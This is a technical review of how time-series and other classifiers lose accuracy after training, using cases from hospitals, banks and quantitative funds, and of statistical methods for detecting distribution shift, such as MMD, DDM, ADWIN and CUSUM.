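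However, decay is a poor guide to which model to use. The large convolutional network had one of the largest decays but was still the most accurate of all 21 models on later years. The small plain network, which had the smallest decay, was 17 points less accurate on those years. Models that start near chance also have little accuracy to lose, so the last column of the table gives each loss as a share of the model's original margin above chance (50% with two balanced classes). By that measure, the convolutional network lost a smaller share than the plain one, and DINOv3-S lost the largest share of the five.

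The ranking also depends on the training date. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen ones lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional ones lost 16.7. Among those trained up to 1978, every type was on average more accurate on later years than on 1978. For example, the large convolutional network scored 85.9% on 1978 and 91.4% on later years. The network didn't change after training, so the later portraits must have been easier to classify.

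Holzinger and Colletti found a similar pattern in text. Among models that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, the one with the lowest error within the training period had one of the largest increases in error on later data. Its error on later data was still lower than that of the simplest networks, whose errors grew less. The four types of network trained to sort scientific papers by subject were almost equally accurate at first and lost about the same amount of accuracy. None of these inputs is a series of measurements, so the ranking of architectures may not carry over to time-series classifiers.

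### How common the loss is

Performance falls after the training period on all six tasks in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues. With ordinary training, accuracy on school portraits fell from 98.0% within the training period, which ended in 1970, to 79.5% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.3% for predicting whether patients would soon return to hospital, and from 58.1% to 54.1% for classifying land use in satellite images.

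These figures don't show how common degradation is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They rejected a rainfall dataset on which a model trained on earlier months reached 46.1% accuracy on later months, compared with 47.6% when the training data included examples from all months. They also required the drop to be gradual, and rejected a drug-discovery dataset because performance fell suddenly in 2017. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about sudden breaks such as a crash.

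In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) studied a broader sample of 242 outcomes, such as a new diagnosis or an abnormal laboratory result. For each year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's to predict whether each outcome would occur in the next three months. They tested both on held-out data from the current year and counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUC was significantly higher, by more than 0.01.

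By this test, 98 of 1,010 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020. Each outcome gives at most one task a year, so at least a quarter of the 2020 tasks had shifted, compared with fewer than 5% of tasks from earlier years. These models were only a year old, so older ones might have done worse.

The share rose to 93% when Ji and colleagues looked for any group of patients for whom the older model performed worse. Their algorithm searches for such groups, which makes finding one more likely, but they confirmed the differences on data that the search had not used. Average performance over all patients can therefore hide worse performance for a few of them. The inputs were tables of recent codes and visits rather than raw time series.

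### A change of hospital record system

A series can also change simply because someone changes how it is recorded. In 2008, a Boston hospital replaced the software that stored its intensive-care measurements. Heart rate was item 211 in the old system and item 220045 in the new one, so a model that used item 211 as an input received no heart-rate values for new patients.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect on 21,877 intensive-care stays. Their models used hourly laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in the unit. They retrained each model every year on all past data, one of several training schemes they compared, and tested it on the following year. The table shows the largest fall in AUC from the first test year, 2003, to any later year:

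| Model | Original item numbers | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last two are recurrent networks, which process the series hour by hour. For the right-hand column, the researchers combined 181 items into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate items fed the same input. This removed most of the loss for every model except the LSTM. Much of the original loss therefore came from how the data were labelled rather than from changes in patients or treatment.

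Yearly retraining did not solve the problem quickly. The training data contained no examples in the new format when the models were tested on the first patients after the switch, and it contained mostly old-format examples for some time afterwards. Only GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover after about two years.

A random split would have hidden much of this. With the original item numbers, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 when patients from all years were shuffled together, but averaged 0.76 when each test year came after the training data. With the grouped inputs, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.85, respectively.

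### Dividing a loss among properties of the series

The cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to find when no one has changed the software. A patient's blood pressure might have the same average as before but a steeper trend or more abrupt jumps. *Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) introduces Time-Series Shift Attribution, a method that estimates how much each such property contributes to a classifier's loss of accuracy.

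The method first reduces each series to 17 kinds of summary. Eight describe the whole series, including its average, trend and main frequency. Six describe short-term behaviour such as jitter, two describe abrupt changes, and one describes how different series move together. The method also adds fixed facts about the patient, such as age.

Suppose the classifier learned from population $P$ and makes more errors on population $Q$. To assess a property $S$, the method compares patients from $P$ and $Q$ who are alike in every other property, written $\tilde X_{-S}$. The attribution score is

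$$\text{Attr}(S) = E\left[R_Q(\tilde X_{-S}) - R_P(\tilde X_{-S})\right],$$

where $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the classifier's average error in each population for patients with those other properties.

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and no other property affects the error rate or varies with age. If 20% of the patients in $P$ and 80% of those in $Q$ are older, the error rate is 14% in $P$ and 26% in $Q$. To score age, the method matches patients on every other property, which leaves the 12-point gap unchanged, so age scores 12. To score the trend in heart rate, it matches patients on every property except that trend. Because this includes age, the gap disappears and the trend scores zero.

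Real patients rarely match exactly, so the method uses one set of models to estimate the two error functions and another to estimate how likely a patient with given properties is to come from $Q$. It combines these estimates in a "doubly robust" estimator, which converges on the right score if either set of models is accurate. The method still requires comparable patients in both populations, and labels from the new one.

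Liu and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care records, using a transformer network that classified patients from 24 hours of measurements. They first created a shift in age, from an average of 57 in the training data to 77 in the test data. Accuracy in predicting death fell from 87.7% to 73.8%. The method correctly gave age the highest score. Reweighting the training data to balance the ages raised accuracy on the older patients.

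In another test, the network learned from the last 24 hours of each stay and then predicted death from the first 24. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.2%. The trend in Braden Activity, a nurse's rating of how much a patient moves about, had the highest score. In sample records, this rating changed late in a stay but was often flat or missing on the first day, so the network had relied on a signal that was not yet available.

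The clearest result came from predicting the need for a ventilator. The network learned from patients' first day in intensive care, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3% on other patients' second day. The ten highest scores all went to properties of the series rather than to fixed facts such as age. Liu and colleagues then tested the network on the other patients' first day, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the change of day, which agrees with the scores.

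The scores don't add up to the total loss. If the new patients differ in a way the records omit, matching cannot remove that difference, and it affects every property's score. A high score is therefore informative only if it stands out from the others. Liu and colleagues built these shifts from patients' ages and hours of stay, not calendar dates, so the results show that the method can trace a loss within time-series data, but they don't show how much hospital series change from year to year.

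### Body sensors on another day

Brain and muscle signals provide a more direct test of time-series classifiers, because researchers can record the same task on several days. Accuracy usually falls between sessions. *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (2026) examines one reason for this in muscle signals (EMG). When users take the electrodes off and put them back on, slight changes in position alter the signal each electrode picks up from the same movement.

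*ATCNet-CIAM for Multi-Session Motor Imagery EEG Signal Classification* (2026) reports lower accuracy across sessions than within a session for brain signals (EEG) recorded while people imagined making movements. With two possible movements and 51 people, accuracy was 89.5% within a session and 81.3% across sessions. With three movements and 11 people, it was 83.6% within a session and 71.4% across sessions.

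The loss was larger in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026), which covers muscle signals from seven kinds of grasp. Even after training on seven sessions, the network correctly classified only 56.7% of examples from new sessions, a drop of more than 20% from its within-session accuracy. Training on more sessions helped, presumably because the training data then included more electrode positions.

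In these tests, each new session changes the electrode placement as well as the date. *MyoFlow* (2026) gives some evidence that the number of days elapsed also matters. It trained a muscle-signal classifier on data from day 1 and tested it on later days, with and without recalibration on two repetitions of the gestures from the new day. Recalibration added 2.0 points of accuracy on day 2 and 8.4 points on day 11. Both versions classified recordings from the same day in each comparison, so the growing difference suggests that the original version was becoming outdated.

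Data from phones and wearable devices can shift in several ways at once. *EmoPhone* (2026) compares three waves of data collected in different years. The distribution of sleep duration differed between waves both among people who reported high stress and among those who reported low stress. Pure label shift would have left both distributions unchanged, so correcting for the new share of stressed people would not be enough. Differences between the participants in each wave may explain part of the change in sleep duration.

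### Harder data or an outdated model

Accuracy may fall because the model is outdated, in which case retraining should help, or because the later data are harder for any model, in which case even a new one would do worse than before. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that researchers often mistake harder data for an outdated model. It is unclear which cause applies in Liu and colleagues' test on the first day in intensive care. Death is probably harder to predict on the first day than on the last, so a network trained on first-day records might also have scored below 90%.

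To separate the causes, Iovine and colleagues compare the old model with one trained on the test period itself. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. The old model retains the fraction

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

of the new model's accuracy, which they cap at 1. They define three measures:

- The **Temporal Adaptation Score** is the old model's average accuracy over the next $n$ periods divided by the average accuracy of the models trained on each of those periods.
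- The **Stability Horizon** is the largest number of periods ahead at which $g$ is still at or above a chosen threshold $\delta$.
- The **Drift Horizon** is the number of periods until the old model's accuracy has moved far enough from its own starting value. A running total starts at zero. Each period adds the absolute difference between the model's accuracy in that period and its starting accuracy, minus an allowance $\epsilon$ for noise, and the total never drops below zero. The horizon is the first period in which the total exceeds a limit $\lambda$.

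The model trained up to 2021 in the invented matrix scored 90%, then 84% and 78%. Newly trained models scored 88% on 2022 and 86% on 2023. Suppose instead that the later data had been harder and the new models had managed only 85% and 80%. With $\delta = 0.95$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.15$, the measures are:

| Measure | New models score 88% and 86% | New models score 85% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
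| Temporal Adaptation Score | 81/87 = 0.93 | 81/82.5 = 0.98 |
| Stability Horizon | 1 year | at least 2 years |
| Drift Horizon | 2 years | 2 years |

The old model's accuracy is identical in both columns, but the first two measures show that retraining would gain much less in the second column. The Drift Horizon cannot show this because its formula does not include the new models. It also uses the absolute size of the change, so a model whose accuracy rises will eventually count as having drifted.

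On the school portraits, one model trained around 1970 scored about 99% within its own period and 77% on later years. Its Temporal Adaptation Score of about 0.90 implies that newly trained models averaged about 86% on those later years. Harder data would then account for roughly 13 of the 22 points lost, and the model's age for the other 9. Holzinger and Colletti's results support this reading. Their large convolutional network scored 97.1% on 1944 after training up to that year, but 85.9% on 1978 after training up to 1978.

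The results on satellite images need more caution because Iovine and colleagues followed each model for at most six years. They report a Drift Horizon of about six years for most methods and describe it as a common limit on adaptation, but they entered a 7 whenever the total never crossed the threshold. For the one method whose values they list in full, eight of the ten entries are 7s, so its average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the test.

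In Ji and colleagues' insurance study, the two comparisons often disagreed. Their main test also compares an old model with a new one on the same data. When they compared the old model's scores before and after the change of year, they flagged 72 tasks, but the main test found no shift in 35 of those. The before-and-after comparison also missed 61 of the 98 tasks that the main test had identified. One of the missed tasks was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better still.

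*Do Personal Adapters Carry Over Across Sessions?* (2026) compares two versions of a model for each of 54 people, using brain signals recorded on two days. One version is tuned to the person's first day and the other to a recording from the second day. Both are scored on the same later recording from the second day, so its difficulty cannot explain any worse result from the first-day version.

The new model is a fair standard only if it has enough training data. A model trained only on a period with few examples will be poor, and the later data will look harder than they are. A 25-day market crash, for example, is too short to provide a usable standard. The Temporal Adaptation Score is also misleading when the signal is weak. If a market classifier's accuracy falls from 52% to 50% while a new model still reaches 52%, the score is 0.96, even though the old classifier is now no better than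 chance. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both accuracies before dividing would give a score of zero.

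## What happened to classifiers in use when conditions changed

People act on a deployed model's predictions, unlike those it makes about past data in a walk-forward test, and the correct answers may arrive months later or never. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that developers have tested most clinical risk models on past data, and that the models' performance in live use has been studied little.

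### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the hospital software company Epic Systems, scores patients for their risk of it, and staff receive an alert when a score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four American health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

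| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between the first row and the fifth, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The total number of alerts barely changed in the first two weeks because the drop in patients offset the rising alert rate.

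Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. They also mention a change in patient demographics, which by itself would be covariate shift.

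Karandeep Singh, an author of the letter, heads the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That committee switched the model off, so the letter is an informed account, but it gives no measurement of the model's accuracy. The count of alerts is not an independent check on the letter, because Singh is also an author of the paper that reports the count.

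Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, and they note that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. The cancellations explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were new or sicker than before.

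Those alerts could still have been right. Suppose that 20% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, or 191 a day. If that number didn't change, the share of correct alerts fell to 14%, but if it rose to 273, the share stayed at 20% and the model was performing as well as before in a hospital with more very ill people. A large rise in correct alerts is plausible, because more than a quarter of patients admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave went on to intensive care or died.

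Pausing the alerts may have been sensible in both cases. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources, and that many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. But a pause also stops correct warnings, and neither paper reports how many cases of sepsis staff caught or missed during the pause.

The alert rate rose at most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more. The average across all 24 hospitals therefore could not show whether the rate had changed at any particular one.

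### British banks in the pandemic

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. About 35%, or roughly nine banks, said it had hurt their models' performance. The sample was 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

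Banks had to recalibrate both their traditional and machine learning models during the Covid pandemic. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) suggests the likely cause was that unemployment rose and many borrowers received mortgage forbearance, which lets them postpone payments.

The 35% is a share of banks, not models, so a bank where one model performed worse counts the same as a bank where every model did. The survey recorded each bank's own judgement of the effect, on a scale from large negative to large positive, and did not collect accuracy figures from before and after. It also did not separate classifiers from other models.

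In August 2020, banks could not yet measure the accuracy of some models. If a credit model predicts whether a borrower will default within a year, a loan from March 2020 has no final label until March 2021. Forbearance can delay the evidence further, because a postponed payment does not count as missed. Any bank that reported trouble with such a model in August was probably relying on early arrears or on unusual inputs and scores.

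The emergency measures also affected the data that banks would later use for training. Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, the government guaranteed the whole loan and lenders did not assess the borrower's creditworthiness. Loan records from 2020 therefore include both borrowers who passed a credit check and borrowers who never had one. A model trained on them without distinguishing the two groups could learn the wrong relation between a borrower's characteristics and default.

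### Losses of quantitative funds

Quantitative funds choose their trades with computer models. A fund can suddenly lose money even when its model is no worse than before, because its return also depends on how much it has borrowed and on what other funds are doing.

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most successful American quantitative funds reported record losses. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Most of the funds that suffered were "market-neutral", meaning they buy some shares and bet against others so that a general rise or fall in the market should cancel out.

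Khandani and Lo's explanation is forced selling. They propose that at least one large fund had to raise cash or reduce its borrowing, perhaps because of losses in an unrelated market, and sold its positions quickly. The sales caused losses at other funds that held similar positions, and those funds then had to sell too.

A fund with $100 million of investors' money might hold $300 million of shares that its model predicts will rise and bet against $300 million of shares that the model predicts will fall. If another fund closes the same positions, and this lowers the first group by 2% and raises the second by 2%, the first fund loses $12 million, or 12% of its capital. If its lender allows total positions of six times capital, the fund must cut them from $600 million to $528 million, which moves prices further against everyone with the same trades. Even if prices later recover completely,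 the fund recovers only part of its loss because it now holds smaller positions. All of this can happen without any model changing or misjudging the companies.

Prices in August 2007 behaved roughly as this account predicts. The affected strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August. Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had just fallen and selling those that had just risen. It lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. Their evidence is indirect because funds keep their positions secret, and Khandani and Lo describe their hypotheses as speculative and tentative.

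A classifier's errors that week would have depended on how far ahead it predicted. Forced selling can briefly reverse the usual relation between a signal and the next return. A model that predicted the next hour or day could therefore have made many errors, while one that predicted the next month might have made few. In the simulations, returns during the disruption were higher the longer the strategy held its positions.

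There is better evidence that risk models failed. Khandani and Lo's 2007 paper on the same events quotes Goldman Sachs's finance chief describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution with a correctly estimated spread, even one such day would be practically impossible. The bank's estimate of the spread was far too low for that week, or the normal distribution was the wrong assumption. The models underestimated the size of losses, which is little evidence of how accurate predictions of direction were.

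Similar episodes occurred in 2026. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) reports that systematic funds lost around 1% in the first half of January on Goldman Sachs's figures, and that US-focused funds lost roughly 2.8% over two weeks on UBS's. In the summer, systematic funds' return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, a loss of about 3%. In the Reuters report *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, Mackenzie and Cooper attribute this loss to crowded trades in volatile markets. Managers who pick shares by their own judgement lost 2.2% over the same weeks.

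October was worse. Systematic funds lost 3.6% and stock pickers lost 3.5%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. A market-neutral index fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, although the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes the losses to the unwinding of crowded positions in AI companies, a reversal of the momentum trade (buying recent winners) and managers cutting risk.

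The stock pickers are the closest comparison group here. They lost almost as much in October as the funds that follow algorithms, which suggests that outdated algorithms were not the main cause of the losses. The comparison is loose because the two groups may have held many of the same technology shares, and some stock pickers also use models.

Some automatic selling doesn't involve predicting prices. A volatility-control fund sells shares when the market becomes more volatile. If it aims for annual volatility of 10% and the market's volatility rises from 10% to 20%, the fund halves its holdings. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that such funds sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November.

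An outsider cannot tell from a fund's returns alone whether its classifier has failed. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) describes funds that lost money both on shares they had bought and on shares they had bet against. Forced selling of crowded positions produces this pattern, and so does a classifier whose predictions have become worse than chance. To tell the two causes apart, an outsider would need the funds' dated predictions and the outcomes over the period each prediction covered.

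### Where the 91% figure comes from

The figure that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four kinds of model on each of 32 historical datasets rather than surveying deployed systems. It found degradation in 91% of the 128 dataset-model pairs.

For each pair, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. A simulation picks a random date, trains the model on the preceding year and then tests it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. The result is the ratio

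$$E_{rel} = \frac{\text{mean squared error at the later date}}{\text{mean squared error at training time}},$$

so a ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted the ratio against the model's age and looked for an upward trend or a widening spread. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for counting a pair as degraded.

The 128 pairs provide much less evidence than 128 independent tests would, because most of the 32 datasets are of two kinds. Fifteen record flight delays at American airports and 11 record American share prices. The other six record waiting times at four clinics and the temperature and humidity in Basel. A different mix of datasets could easily have given a different percentage.

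All the models are regression models, and their squared error can grow for reasons that need not affect a classifier. If a model predicts tomorrow's share price with a typical error of 1%, the error is 50 cents at a price of $50 and a dollar at $100, so the squared error is four times as large although the percentage error is the same. The random forest also has trouble with rising prices, because its trees cannot predict a price above the highest in their training data. A classifier that predicts only "up" or "down" doesn't have to extrapolate in this way.

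The ratio also compares a model only with its own past performance, so it cannot distinguish an outdated model from harder data. Iovine and colleagues warned about confusing the two.

Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes because they wanted to know whether models degrade when nothing obvious has happened. The 91% figure is therefore not evidence about crashes or pandemics. They also kept only pairs that predicted well at first, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.7 and 0.9. Predictions of daily market returns never come close to that level.

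The study's comparisons between models are more useful. On the same weather data, a linear model's error stayed almost flat for several years, while a neural network's grew sharply after about a year. Vela and colleagues conclude that a model's failure cannot be predicted from data drift alone. This conclusion is reasonable and agrees with the differences between architectures in the tests on school portraits, but it is based on simulated ageing.

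### Why field records rarely give a rate or a cause

Labels are part of the problem because they often arrive late, as with loans, and because using the model can change them. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Even complete labels can shift for reasons unrelated to patients. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented diagnoses of sepsis rose measurably after differences in reimbursement gave hospitals a reason to record it.

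Users such as nurses are also more likely to report false alarms than missed cases, because only the false alarms interrupt their work. Missed cases can be found when there is a separate measurement to compare with the model. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and failed to capture the swine flu epidemic. The failure was visible because health authorities were counting flu cases by other means.

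Selective publication can also distort estimates of how often models fail. Suppose 100 hospitals use a model, which fails at ten of them and works at the other 90. If five of the ten publish an account and none of the 90 does, every published case is a failure. If the ten keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits, no failures are published. In both cases, the true failure rate is 10%, but readers can't determine that from the published accounts.

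To find the cause, an investigator would need to know what would have happened without the pandemic, but every hospital in the sepsis study went through it. The patients, treatments, staff workload and number of beds in use all changed within weeks in spring 2020. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the combined effect of these changes to whichever one the investigator had in mind.

A hospital can create part of the missing comparison by running a model silently, so that it computes scores that staff do not see. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for models that are new to a hospital. It would also work for a suspended model, because doctors would treat patients without its influence and the hospital could later compare the hidden scores with the diagnoses. Running a newly trained model on the same patients would also show whether the old one was outdated.

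## Detecting a shift, and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

An operator who logs a classifier's inputs and errors can look for a shift while the classifier is in use. Input tests compare new inputs with old ones, error monitors track how often the classifier is wrong, and break tests check for a change in the measured series. Each method can flag harmless changes and misses some harmful ones.

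### Input tests

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar inputs are within each period with how similar they are across periods. A kernel $k$ scores the similarity of two inputs, from 1 for identical ones to almost 0 for very different ones. If $X$ and $X'$ are random inputs from the old period, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are random inputs from the new one, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Z,Z') - 2\,E\,k(X,Z).$$

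With most common kernels, the maximum mean discrepancy between the inputs from two periods is zero only if their distributions are identical. Chance alone produces some difference in a finite sample, so the analyst repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the two periods and recalculates the value. The analyst raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Another input test trains a second classifier to tell the periods apart:

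1. Pool equal numbers of old and new inputs, and label each with its period.
2. Train the second classifier on half of the pool to predict the period.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too high to be luck. With 200 independent inputs in that half, guessing would reach 56% only about 5% of the time.

The same procedure estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. With 20,000 inputs instead of 200, an accuracy of 50.6% is enough to trigger an alarm, so a test on a large sample can detect shifts far too small to matter.

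Overlapping input windows can ruin the classifier test, because a random split of the pool puts near-copies in both halves. A nearest-neighbour classifier could then identify the period almost perfectly even if nothing had changed. Holding out whole blocks of time, with gaps between them, prevents this.

Neither test can detect pure concept drift, such as when the factory in the earlier example lowered its threshold for calling a bearing worn. An input test on the vibration readings would raise an alarm 5% of the time, just as it would if the threshold had stayed the same.

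### Error monitors

Once inspectors reported which bearings were worn, the factory would see that the classifier had started making mistakes and discover the change. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, formalises this check. After $i$ predictions with known answers, the error rate is $p_i$ and its standard error is $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. DDM stores the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ from when their sum was lowest as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

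For example, after 40 evenly spread errors in 400 predictions, $p$ is 0.10, $s$ is 0.015 and the drift limit is 0.145. If the true error rate then jumps to 30%, the running rate crosses the limit after about 70 more labels. If the jump comes after 4,000 predictions, detection takes about 200 labels, because the new errors are averaged with many more earlier results.

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids the dilution by discarding old results. At each new label, it tries cutting its record of $n$ results into an older part of length $n_0$ and a newer part of length $n_1$. It drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

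$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

where a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. With $\delta = 0.05$, the same jump gives these approximate delays:

| Predictions before the jump | Labels until alarm, DDM | Labels until alarm, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 70 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 165 |

ADWIN is slower after a short history because its limit allows for the many cuts it tries.

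Error monitors have great difficulty detecting shifts in weak signals. If the correlation between neighbouring daily returns flips from 0.05 to −0.05, the classifier's error rate rises from 48.4% to 51.6%. Apart from chance fluctuations, the running error rate would never reach DDM's limit, which is 53.1% after 1,000 days at the old rate.

Waiting for labels adds to these delays. A classifier that predicts 20 days ahead gets its first label from the new period 20 days into it, and labels for a model of loan defaults may take a year.

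### Break tests

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations that are too small to be alarming individually. Suppose an engineer rescales a bearing's vibration readings so that healthy ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the engineer computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

after each reading $x_t$ and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 4. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero while the bearing is healthy. In this invented series, the average rises to about 1.5 from the seventh reading:

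| $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the fourth since the change. A rule that flags single readings above 3 would have raised no alarm.

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but detects shifts later. For independent, normally distributed readings, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 340 readings and detects a rise of 1.5 after 4.75 readings on average. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 930 readings and detects the same rise one reading later on average.

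A Chow test suits a date that the analyst already suspects, such as the day a factory replaced a sensor. It fits one regression with $k$ coefficients to all $n$ observations, then separate regressions before and after the date. If the sums of squared errors are $R$, $R_1$ and $R_2$, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R - R_1 - R_2)/k}{(R_1 + R_2)/(n-2k)}.$$

A large $F$ statistic means that separate regressions before and after a given date fit much better than a single regression, so the coefficients have probably changed. If the analyst picks the date after looking at the data, the usual limit is too low, because the largest of many $F$ statistics will be high by chance. The sup-F test compares this largest value with a higher limit. If the test covers one coefficient in a long series and excludes dates near either end, the 5% limit rises from about 3.8 to between 8 and 9.

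Bai and Perron extended the approach to several unknown breaks. Their procedure chooses the division into segments that has the smallest total squared error. It computes the error of every possible segment once, then uses the stored results to build the best division into two segments, three segments and so on. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026) applies the procedure to daily Airbnb data, with at most five breaks and at least 128 days per segment. That minimum prevents spurious short regimes, but it would also prevent the procedure from isolating a 25-day crash.

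The software package *Rbreak* (2026) adds linear restrictions on the coefficients. For instance, an analyst could require the third segment to have the same coefficients as the first, which would describe a market that returned to its old state after a crisis.

Several breaks close together make detection harder. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) compares its own method with another, GETS. Both start with a possible step at every date and keep only the steps that the data support. In the paper's simulations, GETS detected breaks much less well when eight of ten series had breaks, four of them twice, than when four series had one each. Both methods often placed moderate breaks in a period next to the true one. For small breaks, many of the false detections were far from any real break.

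A break test can also reveal concept drift if the regression includes the labels. An analyst could regress tomorrow's return on today's and test whether the coefficient changed. If the correlation flipped from 0.05 to −0.05 at a known date, the analyst would need about 1,570 trading days (more than six years) of data on each side of that date to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### Why dependent data raise false alarms

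These calculations assume independent observations. If a high reading tends to follow another high one, a run of them can look like a lasting rise. When neighbouring readings have correlation $\phi$, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the average of $n$ readings is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

A standard test of the mean leaves out the second factor. If its intended false-alarm rate is 5%, the actual rate in a long series is:

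| Correlation between neighbours | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 26% |
| 0.85 | 58% |

The dependence between readings can also change. In one simulation in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026), the correlation jumps from 0.30 to 0.85 while the mean and variance stay the same. A test of the mean would then raise more alarms even though the mean hasn't changed. An input test on windows of 20 readings could detect the change in correlation, because the readings within each window would follow one another more closely.

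One correction is to use standard errors that allow for dependence. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis* uses the Newey–West version, which adds the estimated correlations between nearby days to the variance. The correction reduces statistical power because, at a correlation of 0.5, 500 readings contain only as much information about the mean as 167 independent ones.

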